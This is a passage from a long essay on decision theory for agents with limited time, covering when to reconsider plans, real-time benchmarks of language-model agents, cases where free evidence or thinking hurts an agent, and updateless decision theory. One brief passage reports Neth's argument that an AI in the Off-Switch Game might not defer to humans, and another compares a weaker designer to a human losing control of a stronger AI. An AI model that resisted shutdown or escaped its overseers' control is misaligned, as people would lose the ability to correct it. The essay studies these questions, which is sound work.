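An agent that has committed to several moves must also decide when to reconsider the plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions play their own role in the reasoning of agents with limited time, and that we shouldn't reduce them to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (2013) summarise his view in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. On this view, an intention is a plan that the agent is committed to achieving, which gives the agent new problems to solve and rules out conflicting options. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has to work out how to get to the station, but needn't consider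 invitations for half past nine.

Committing to a plan saves thought only if the agent usually doesn't reconsider it, but an agent that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that no longer make sense. Rao and Georgeff describe the task as balancing commitment against reconsideration.

A simple model shows how this balance depends on the rate of change. Suppose road closures make a driver's route useless μ times an hour on average, and all driving is wasted until the driver next checks the route. Each check takes c hours. If the driver checks every T hours and closures are fairly rare, the fraction of time lost is about

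$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\mu T}{2},$$

which is smallest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{2c/\mu}.$$

If a check takes one minute and a closure happens every eight hours on average, the driver should check about every 31 minutes. If closures are four times as common, the driver should check only twice as often, about every 15 minutes. An agent should therefore reconsider more often when the world changes faster, but less than proportionally, because more frequent checks take up more of the day.

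A driver who hears about road closures on the radio can reconsider the route only when there is relevant news, which can work better than any fixed schedule. This requires the agent to notice the news while it is busy with something else, and many language-model agents can't do that while they are reasoning.

### Language models against a running clock

Many tests of language-model agents, like much of their training, pause the environment while the model thinks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical or simulated bodies, notes that these tests measure what a model decides but not whether it decides in time. According to the survey, researchers also rarely specify what a robot should do while its model is reasoning. The robot could hold its pose, continue its last command or retreat to a safe position. Choosing that default is also a decision,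 and it may matter more than the model's eventual answer.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to pause a game while a model responds. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted actions in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, with the last command still in force, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

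Even Jev was often too slow. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the position, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The turn came one square late and ended the game. Speed alone wasn't enough, since no model in the comparison averaged more than 16.62.

A slow response might reflect a slow computer instead of too much thinking. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using three clocks on 50 tasks, which include games, live auctions and ticket sales. The first clock stops while the model thinks, the second runs in real time, and the third advances one second for every 64 tokens (word fragments) the model writes. On the third clock, a model that writes more acts later, however fast its computer is. The table shows some of the success rates at low and high reasoning effort.

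| Model | Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By tokens written | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real time | 16% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | By tokens written | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Real time | 6% | 8% |

More reasoning helped all six of the models that Tang and colleagues tested this way when the clock was paused, but it helped some and hurt others when the clock was running. The difference in the last row is only one task in fifty, but Claude Opus 5's fall from 44% to 30% is harder to attribute to chance. The extra reasoning presumably still improved its choices, but many of them came too late.

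The best of the twelve models in the study had a success rate of 44% in real time. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge classify 2,326 failed attempts, and it attributed 41% of them to problems with timing. In the largest group, 19% of all failures, the model didn't adjust its reasoning to the time available. In a board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline, kept rechecking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds. Other models failed to reconsider. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly stopped sales for some cancelled cruises, but an update then put one of them back on sale. The model received the new screen and moved on without stopping sales for that cruise again.

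Three fast models with no adjustable reasoning effort almost never thought for too long, but they were the most likely to act when they should have waited or wait when they should have acted. Humans succeeded 72% of the time in games, compared with 32% for the best model, but only 7% of the time on web tasks with detailed instructions, where the best model succeeded 52% of the time.

One response is to run a fast and a slow model side by side, much as Muppidi and colleagues do with their planner. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tests this with models from the DeepSeek family. As the games got harder, the score of an agent that always answered within one step of the game fell from 0.89 to 0.15. As time pressure rose, the score of an agent that always finished its plan fell from 0.92 to 0.05. A combined agent, in which the fast model could read the slow one's unfinished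 reasoning, fell only to 0.50 as the games got harder and to 0.58 as time pressure rose. The combined agent uses the best answer so far, as an anytime reasoner allows, but the fast model has to extract that answer from the slow one's reasoning.

The advantage may depend on the models. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, the same arrangement did poorly with a small model trained on games that paused while it reasoned. Training a single model on games that kept running worked much better. During this training, the model received new observations while it was still reasoning, and the game gradually sped up. The table shows how attempts ended in a version of the road-crossing game Frogger that the models hadn't trained on. The game ran at the fastest speed, advancing after every 50 tokens.

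| Training | Won | Wrong move | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that wait | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning before each move | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Against a clock that speeds up, with new observations during reasoning | 69% | 12% | 19% |

The model trained in games that wait never made a wrong move, but at this speed it never won either. The fixed limit removed every delay but left the model too little time to work out a safe move. The third model made some errors of both kinds but won far more often. In the Snake game, receiving new observations during reasoning raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at a moderate speed. It made little difference at higher speeds, where gradually speeding up the game during training helped more. These results come from one small model in simple games, and the method only works if the trainer can control the speed of the world.

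Pan and colleagues instead moved the slow thinking to the time between games, when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score in separate trial games. After two rounds, Jev's average score in live games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

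## Can free thinking make an agent worse off?

If thinking took no time or resources, Good's theorem would seem to recommend thinking before every choice. But the theorem depends on the assumptions that Skyrms states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that it also requires credences to form an ordinary probability distribution. Philosophers and statisticians have found cases where one of these conditions fails and the agent does better to refuse free information. They mostly discuss information from observations, and some of their cases look different when the information comes from thinking.

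### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Good's proof requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that no agent should be certain of this. A stroke could impair a person's reasoning, and an AI system can malfunction. An agent that gave bad updating a probability of zero could never come to suspect it, even after learning that it had taken a drug that causes fallacious reasoning.

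In Neth's main example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased either way. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss, she considers heads and tails equally likely, so neither bet is better than declining. She also thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The small bet on heads would then be worth 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ $0.33, and the large one 4/3 − 10/3 = −$2.

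But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that seeing the first toss will make her overconfident, say 95% sure that the second will land the same way. (Neth uses 90%, but at that figure the two bets would look equally good to her.) She would then choose the large bet. Watching the first toss before she decides is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. In that case she should look away, although the information is free, true and relevant. She may in fact be a perfect reasoner, since the argument needs only her doubt. Neth suggests that similar doubts explain why people sometimes sensibly refuse medical tests. A patient may suspect that a small rise in some blood marker, still within the normal range, would alarm them more than it should.

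Neth also proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, makes free information harmful in some possible choice, and that such doubt never makes information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best.

The same problem arises for an agent that only thinks. Suppose it has to choose among several answers, and its first answer is right 60% of the time. If it reasons further and the reasoning is sound, its new answer will be right 90% of the time. If the reasoning is unsound, the new answer will be right only 30% of the time. With a probability s of unsound reasoning, the agent's chance of being right after thinking is

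$$0.9(1-s) + 0.3s = 0.9 - 0.6s.$$

This is above 60% only if s is below one half. If the agent thinks its reasoning goes wrong more than half the time, it should give its first answer, even if thinking is free.

The harm disappears if the agent can always recognise a bad run and go back to its first answer. Assuming its first answers are equally good whether or not the later reasoning is sound, its chance of being right is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.6s, which never falls below 60%. Recognising only some of the bad runs can be enough. If s is 60%, an agent that always trusts its later answer is right 54% of the time, and one that catches half its bad runs is right 63% of the time. But if it also mistakenly throws out a third of its sound runs, it is right only 59% of the time, which is again worse than the 60% it would get without thinking.

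Neth's general results carry over less neatly than the example does. Ann's mistake is to depart from her current plan for what to believe after seeing heads. For an agent that hasn't finished thinking, such a departure may be an improvement. The booking program might plan to raise its credence to 80% if it finds routes that reach all but one address, then realise during the search that it had miscalculated the 80%. Its mistakes and corrections are related to which booking is best, so the assumption behind Neth's proofs can fail. The agent needs to estimate how often further reasoning makes its answers worse, not how often it departs from its plan.

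*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies the argument to a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. In the Off-Switch Game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI agent always defers to humans because it is uncertain about their preferences. Neth objects that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

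### Making the act depend on an answer

An agent that updates perfectly, and knows that it does, can still end up worse off by looking at free evidence. Ahmed and Salow show this in *Don't Look Now* by adding bets to a sixty-position version of Williamson's unmarked clock, where a glance always favours the wrong answer about whether the hand points to an odd or even number. One bet pays a dollar if the number is odd, the other pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Before looking, you think each bet is worth 50 cents, so you buy neither. After looking, you are two-thirds confident of the wrong answer, so you always buy the losing bet and lose 60 cents.

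Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't avoid this by noticing, for example, that your evidence leaves only positions 51 to 53 and working out that the hand must be at 52, because a glance gives you this evidence without telling you exactly what it is. Another objection is that people would put most of their credence on the middle position, and looking would help if you put 80% on it. Ahmed and Salow reply that whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25%, there is still some price for the bets at which looking makes you worse off.

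Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an observation exclude one another. The possible results of glancing at the clock, such as "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54", overlap. Many computations satisfy Good's assumption. For example, a program that reports whether it found a full set of routes can't report both that it did and that it didn't. A reasoner that relies on a vague impression of how promising an argument looks may be more like the person glancing at the clock.

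Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais and is about preferences rather than perception. A fair lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

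Most people prefer W to X, but they prefer Z to Y because Z guarantees a million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, since Y is W, and Z is X, with the same million added when the number is above 11. Some decision theorists still consider these preferences reasonable.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out whether the number is above 11 before choosing. If it is, the two gambles in each pair pay the same amount. If it isn't, W is the same as Y and X is the same as Z, so the person must rank both pairs the same way. They will therefore be willing to give up W for X or Z for Y. In at least one of the two choices, the information can only lead them to switch to a gamble they considered worse before finding out. Calculating whether the number was above 11 would have the same effect if two distant digits of pi determined it.

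Ahmed and Salow conclude that "look before you leap" is not always good advice. They propose that an agent should instead make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent may not need to learn the answer to do this. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose heads or tails based on the coin's metal.

They prove this by noting that an agent free to choose any rule linking answers to acts can choose one that picks the same act whatever the answer. Everything it could do before is still available, so its best option is at least as good. The proof requires only that the agent rank its options consistently. It works even with Allais's preferences, because the person can choose the rule "W, whatever the number" in one case and "Z, whatever the number" in the other.

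Learning an answer is usually a way to make an act depend on it, but not always the best way. Ann could ask a friend to watch the first toss and place the small bet on whichever side lands up. This would be worth $0.33 however likely she is to become overconfident. Similarly, an agent that distrusts its reasoning can decide in advance how to act on each possible output of a computation, instead of choosing afterwards based on what it then believes.

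### Credences that are not ordinary probabilities

The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who also wrote about Savage's digit of pi, studied which theories would ever let an agent pay to avoid free data. In a 2008 passage that Neth quotes, they say that the only theory they know of that never allows this is Bayesian decision theory with a single, proper, countably additive prior (the set of credences the agent starts with).

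*Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that under the plausible decision rules now available, Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents whose credences are ranges rather than single numbers. *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, by Wheeler, gives an example that comes from Seidenfeld. An agent's credence that Germany will win the next football World Cup ranges from 10% to 90%. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent must either take a bet or pay 50 cents to get out of it. The bet wins one euro if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't win. Otherwise it loses one euro.

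The chance of a match is exactly 50%, whatever Germany's chances are, so the agent should take the bet, which is worth zero on average. But once the agent sees the coin land heads, a match means that Germany wins, and its credence in that could be as low as 10%. An agent that goes by the worst case now values the bet at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80 euros and pays the 50 cents. It would do the same after tails, so it would rather not see the coin. If the parity of a distant digit of pi replaced the coin, computing the digit would harm the agent in the same way.

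The other two conditions concern infinitely many possibilities. A prior is proper if its probabilities add up to one, and it is countably additive if the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. A prior that treats all whole numbers as equally likely can't meet both conditions, because the sum is infinite if each number has the same positive weight, and zero if each has a probability of zero, even though one of the numbers must be right.

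Suppose an agent knows that two programs will each eventually stop, and treats every possible running time as equally likely. It can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the second program runs longer than the first. It has no reason to favour either program, so it gives the bet a 50% chance of winning and declines. Then it runs the first program for free and sees it stop after a million steps. Only finitely many running times are shorter than that and infinitely many are longer, so the agent becomes certain that the second program will run longer, and buys the bet. It would have reached the same conclusion whatever number it saw. So before running the program, the agent could foresee that doing so would lead it to pay 60 cents for a bet it valued at 50 cents.

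This case involves only computation, but it is easy to avoid. An agent won't always conclude that the other program takes longer if it considers extremely long running times increasingly improbable, so that the probabilities add up to one. Neth sets the issue aside by considering only finitely many possibilities, which is enough for many practical decisions.

### When others know what an agent knows

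In games, learning can make an agent worse off even if nothing is wrong with its credences and it reasons perfectly. Wheeler presents an example from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne, and the following story adapts it to trucking.

A truck owner is deciding whether to invest in new trucks. At the same time, a firm is deciding whether to stay with this owner or sign with one of two rivals. Only one rival is reliable, and the firm thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one. If the owner doesn't invest, they make 1. If the owner invests, they make 2 if the firm stays and nothing if it leaves. New trucks would lower prices all over town, so the firm makes ten times as much if the owner invests, whichever option the firm chooses.

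| The firm's choice | Firm's profit if the owner invests | Firm's profit if the owner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0.2 |
| Sign with the reliable rival | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sign with the unreliable rival | 0 | 0 |

If the firm doesn't know which rival is reliable, signing with either makes an average of 1.5 if the owner invests and 0.15 if not, so the firm stays. The owner can work this out and invests, and both make 2. If the firm has computed which rival is reliable, and the owner knows it has, the firm will leave whether or not the owner invests. The owner therefore doesn't invest, and the firm makes 0.3 and the owner 1. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of summer-school slides, points out that both players would prefer the second player (here, the firm) to stay ignorant, provided the first would know of any change.

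That condition matters. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, the philosopher Hailin Liu considers a version in which the second player learns the truth but the first wrongly believes that the second hasn't. In the story, the owner then invests, and the firm signs with the reliable rival and makes 3. If the owner instead wrongly believes that the firm has done the computation, the owner doesn't invest, and the firm stays and makes 0.2.

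| | Owner thinks the firm doesn't know | Owner thinks the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't know | 2 | 0.2 |
| Firm knows | 3 | 0.3 |

If the owner's beliefs stay the same, the firm makes more when it knows which rival is reliable. The harm comes only from the owner thinking the firm knows, which reduces what the firm makes whether or not it does know. Good's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the state of the world is independent of the agent's decision to learn. For the firm, that state includes the owner's investment, which depends on the firm's decision.

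The same problem arises with computation, where it may be harder to avoid. A firm that is offered a sealed report about its rivals can visibly refuse it. If the firm could instead work out the answer from data it already has, it would have to convince the owner that it hadn't done so and wouldn't before signing. As computing gets cheaper, the owner has more reason to assume that the firm knows the answer, so the firm could end up with 0.2 without having done any thinking.

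### Disregarding a conclusion

Savage thought it almost obvious that information can't harm a lone decision-maker, because "the person is free to ignore the observation". Osborne gives the same reason for thinking that only players in games can lose by learning. If they are right, an agent that can disregard what it has learned never needs to avoid learning it. Wheeler disagrees, citing the World Cup bet. The agent in that bet would avoid the loss if it kept treating a match as 50% likely, but its own rules for updating and choosing require it to pay the 50 cents.

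An agent that is allowed to disregard a conclusion must also be able to act as it would have without the information, which people often find difficult. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber studied participants who had to predict how well uninformed people would perform. In their first experiment, most participants hired informed agents instead of uninformed ones and earned less as a result.

A program can do this more easily, because it can save its first answer before it continues. But it must also know when to return to that answer. If it always returned, it would gain nothing from thinking, and if it decides case by case, the faulty reasoning may also corrupt that decision. For example, an overconfident Ann thinks the large bet is good, so she sees no reason to ignore the first toss. The agent needs a test that doesn't rely on the reasoning being judged. The booking program has such a test when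 it finds a set of routes, since a simple check can confirm that they reach every address. A conclusion that no such routes exist is harder to test, unless the program writes out a proof that a separate checker can verify.

In the game with the truck owner, the firm's ability to disregard what it works out about the rivals helps only if the owner believes the firm will do so. If the firm could convince the owner in advance that it would stay regardless, the owner would invest and both would make 2, so the computation would do no harm. A promise alone may not convince the owner, because if the owner invests, the firm can make 3 by breaking the promise.

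## Should an agent follow a policy chosen before it did the thinking?

In the game with the truck owner, a firm that really would stay, whatever it worked out about the rivals, would have made more money. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should behave this way without having to sign anything. They think it should follow the policy that looked best before it did the thinking, even if the thinking shows that it will now lose by doing so.

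### Paying up on a digit of pi

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov about an imaginary being called Omega that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies. In the original, Omega tosses a coin, but *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces it with a logical coin, a computable fact that the agent hasn't yet computed. If the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

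Before computing the digit, the agent considers odd and even equally likely. A policy of paying is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent then computes the digit, which is 8. Omega asks for the $100, and paying can no longer bring any benefit. The computation has reversed the agent's preference, and it contains no mistake. But if the agent is disposed to reverse its preference in this way, Omega won't reward it when a digit turns out to be odd.

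*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a second program to face Omega in its place. The AI can't compute the digit of pi, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will write a program that pays, even though the program will find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI would refuse to pay in the program's place, it wants its successor to behave differently from itself.

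Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write Dai's second version of the theory as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big).$$

Here Π is the set of policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and u is utility. The expectation uses the agent's prior p, even after the agent has learned more.

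Dai's first version chose one act at a time, still using the prior, which could lead to a worse choice. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, forgetting the first choice before making the second. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that it presses green on the other occasion is less than one in three, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Choosing the whole policy at once leads it to press green twice.

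Many philosophers find such advice hard to accept. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* reports that Schwarz called similar advice from a related theory "insane". Critics think the agent knows its situation and should do what is best in it. Demski replies in *Coherent Care* (2026) that we should judge a way of deciding as we judge a design, by how well it does on average across the whole problem. That average includes the case where the digit is odd, so paying is better by this standard.

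### Supposing that a digit is different

We can easily imagine a coin landing the other way, but the 10,000th digit of pi couldn't have been odd. When a digit is odd, Omega still has to work out what the agent would have done if that digit had been even. Nesov suggests that Omega could replace each call in the agent's program to the procedure that computes the digit with the result "even", then run the edited program.

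A commenter on Nesov's post objected that the agent might use the fact in many places, so the answer depends on which edits Omega makes. Nobody knows how to edit a program so that 1 is an even number. The problem is much clearer if Omega predicts what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, because Omega can run the unedited program with that message as its input. But this works only if the agent doesn't check the message.

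Another suggestion, from the discussion of the 2012 post, is for Omega to compare the lengths of two proofs. Omega would look for the shortest proof that an even digit implies that the agent pays, and the shortest proof that an even digit implies that the agent refuses, and go by whichever is shorter. Both proofs exist because a false statement implies everything, but a proof that goes through the agent's program may be much shorter than one that goes through the digits of pi. The rule becomes unreliable if the digit is so easy to compute that the shortest proofs don't involve the agent's program.

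In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly complains that the inventors of functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes supposing a mathematical falsehood is true. The logical mugging is therefore less well defined than the version with a coin. The next problem creates a similar conflict but doesn't require imagining different mathematics.

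### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the closed box get $1,000,000 and agents that take both get $1,000.

In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has too little computing time to run the agent's program to the end, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor exactly. If it does so before choosing, it learns whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details of the simulation, so it leaves the closed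 box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent too slow to run the simulation could have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

The agent's extra computing time is harmless if the agent settles on taking one box before it simulates the predictor. The predictor can follow that short reasoning, so it fills the box. The agent may then run the simulation and confirm that the money is there, as long as it still leaves the $1,000 in the other box.

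The predictor doesn't need to prove what the agent will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how logical induction, which sets market-like prices on unproved claims, lets a limited reasoner that is still looking for proofs estimate whether another agent will cooperate. A predictor could use the same method to estimate how likely the agent is to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever that probability is at least 95%, the agent does best to take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the probability, the agent should always take one box.

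### Choosing a policy early

An agent can get these results without ignoring everything it learns. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a method that uses the same logical inductor twice. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for n steps.

1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), which gives it rough credences.
2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's credences after all n steps and outputs an act.
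3. It uses the rough credences to estimate the expected utility of following each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the resulting credences to the chosen policy and performs the act that comes out.

In symbols, if E<sub>f(n)</sub> is the expectation after the short run and P<sub>n</sub> the credences after the long one, the agent computes

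$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} E_{f(n)}\big[U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\big], \qquad \text{act} = \hat{\pi}(P_n).$$

One policy is to take whichever act looks best after the full run. This is the right policy for the booking program, which faces no predictor. To choose it, the early reasoner only needs to know that more thinking usually helps. The agent would choose "pay, whatever the digit" against Omega and "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" in Agent Simulates Predictor. This approach is much like Ahmed and Salow's advice to link acts to answers in advance.

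Policy selection doesn't always lead an agent to pay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster will cost the agent $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent using policy selection refuses to pay, because with a policy of paying it would get the letter 99% of the time and lose $990 on average, and its chance of disaster would still be 1%. An agent that chooses only after getting the letter may pay, reasoning that paying would be a sign that it is safe.

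The answer depends on when the agent chooses its policy. Suppose it has an hour and needs ten minutes to compute the 10,000th digit of pi. Let p be its credence that the digit is odd and r its credence that Omega will keep to the offer. A policy of paying is worth 10,000pr − 100(1 − p). The table gives invented figures for policies chosen at different times.

| Policy chosen after | Credence that the digit is odd (p) | Credence that Omega keeps to the offer (r) | Value of a policy of paying |
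|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 50% | 0.5% | −$25 |
| One minute | 50% | 90% | $4,450 |
| Twenty minutes | 0% | 99% | −$100 |

After one second, the agent understands so little that it wrongly refuses. After twenty minutes, it understands Omega well but also knows the digit. It will adopt the valuable policy only if it chooses sometime in between. If the digit were easy enough to compute in half a second, all of these times would be too late. Demski notes that one can always make f(n) smaller to cover easier digits, but the agent then has to choose its policies using cruder beliefs.

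For some problems, an agent may know too much from the start to choose its policy early enough. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it some unrelated goal. The creator reads the agent's program and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, but it would rather plant flowers than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will plant them. But if it knows from the start that it exists, there is no earlier point at which it could choose without that knowledge.

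Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose f. One commenter suggested adding an earlier stage to decide how the early stage chooses a policy. According to a later comment, this gives more protection from damaging facts but leaves the first decision to an even more foolish reasoner. On this view, no general solution can exist, because the agent would have to know which facts to ignore before it had thought about any of them. Designers may still find values of f that work well for the problems their agents meet.

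A different problem, Troll Bridge, seems to defeat the method for every f that keeps growing. To learn what different policies do, the agent sometimes explores by picking one more or less at random. It wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Crossing for any other reason is safe.

Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stays away, although it could have crossed safely. The explosions it sees when exploring seem to confirm the proof. A smaller f(n) only delays when the early reasoner finds the argument.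 Demski was fairly sure of this but hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

### A weaker reasoner in charge of a stronger one

When an agent is uncertain only about a coin flip, it can write its whole policy in two lines, one for heads and one for tails. Standard models of updateless agents work like this. The agent knows all of logic from the start, so its reasoning never improves, and its later selves only have to look up what to do.

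An agent that is still thinking can't write such a list. Even if 40 binary digits were enough to record what an hour's reasoning concluded, the list would need about a trillion lines. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) points out that the early agent must instead choose a complicated program for its later self to run. The later self will know more mathematics and reason better, so the early one can't predict what it will do. Garrabrant compares this to a human trying to keep a more powerful AI doing what the human wants. In both cases, the weaker party starts in control because it designs the stronger one, but it may not stay in control.

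Garrabrant adds that an agent whose earlier and later selves never conflict needs a single centre of control throughout its life. That centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent has to use all its extra ability to serve it. Policy selection only partly meets this requirement, because the early reasoner chooses the program but may have little idea how it will behave when given credences that the early reasoner couldn't have formed itself.

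### Policies that never learn

An updateless agent can still react to what it learns, because its policy can specify different actions for different findings. Its prior causes trouble when the agent's behaviour in one situation affects what it gets in another.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example in which Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid on tails. Under the agent's prior, paying is still worth $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world it knew from the start wasn't real. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by then, and even more so if Omega uses a digit of pi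 instead of a coin.

In a second example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse offers like Omega's. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth, so its expected value under the prior is $2,475. If the lizards' reward is $6,000, a policy of refusing has an expected value of $3,000, so the agent refuses. It keeps refusing even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth. If the prior gave Lizard World only a 1% chance, the agent would still refuse for a reward of $500,000.

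To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many possibilities, some of which will resemble Lizard World. A commenter objected that ordinary agents have a similar problem, since they might avoid apples all their lives in case someone rewards them for it after death. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski agreed but argued that updateless agents are worse off, because they face the apple problem too and the methods that help ordinary agents with it don't help with Lizard World.

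Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent at time t chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have after updating on its first g(t) observations. g(t) may lag far behind t but grows without limit. Suppose the lag is a year. If Omega uses the same coin every week, the agent pays 52 times, loses $5,200 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because it hasn't yet updated on the latest toss, and gains $4,950 a week on average. It also stops worrying about the lizards once enough of its evidence of Earth is more than a year old.

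This agent isn't consistent over time. At the start, it prefers to keep paying after the first year, so if it could rewrite its own program, it would remove the rule that makes it stop. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay raises this objection, saying that an updateless agent departs from the best act in its situation only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not be a good reason, because a broad prior is a crude guess made before the agent knew anything.

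Demski supports this with the example of an AI that knows exactly what humans value but has narrowed their prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster if the other is correct. Once the AI found out which one was right, its designers would want it to update on that rather than keep compromising between the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse. Demski does not claim that Eventual Learning is itself a requirement of rationality.

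The critic also assumes that an updateless agent would never want to rewrite itself, which nobody had proved when Demski wrote the essay. Demski and colleagues later proved it under some assumptions, mainly that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Any policy that includes a rewrite then has the same utility as a policy that produces the same behaviour without one, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once can't strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

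They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, which leaves its later selves nothing to work out. In Dai's first version, later selves do decide for themselves, but one of their proofs for it has to assume that the agent's separate choices never work against each other. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a technical note that tries to extend their work, observes that they also assume logical omniscience. An agent that knows all of logic already knows how every logical coin lands, so the theorems don't yet show that an agent which is still thinking would want to stay updateless about mathematics.

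An updateless agent should keep every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, but updateless theorists disagree about how early that time should be. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) attacks this part of the theory most strongly. Wyeth argues that if the agent also goes back to its earlier beliefs about logic, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

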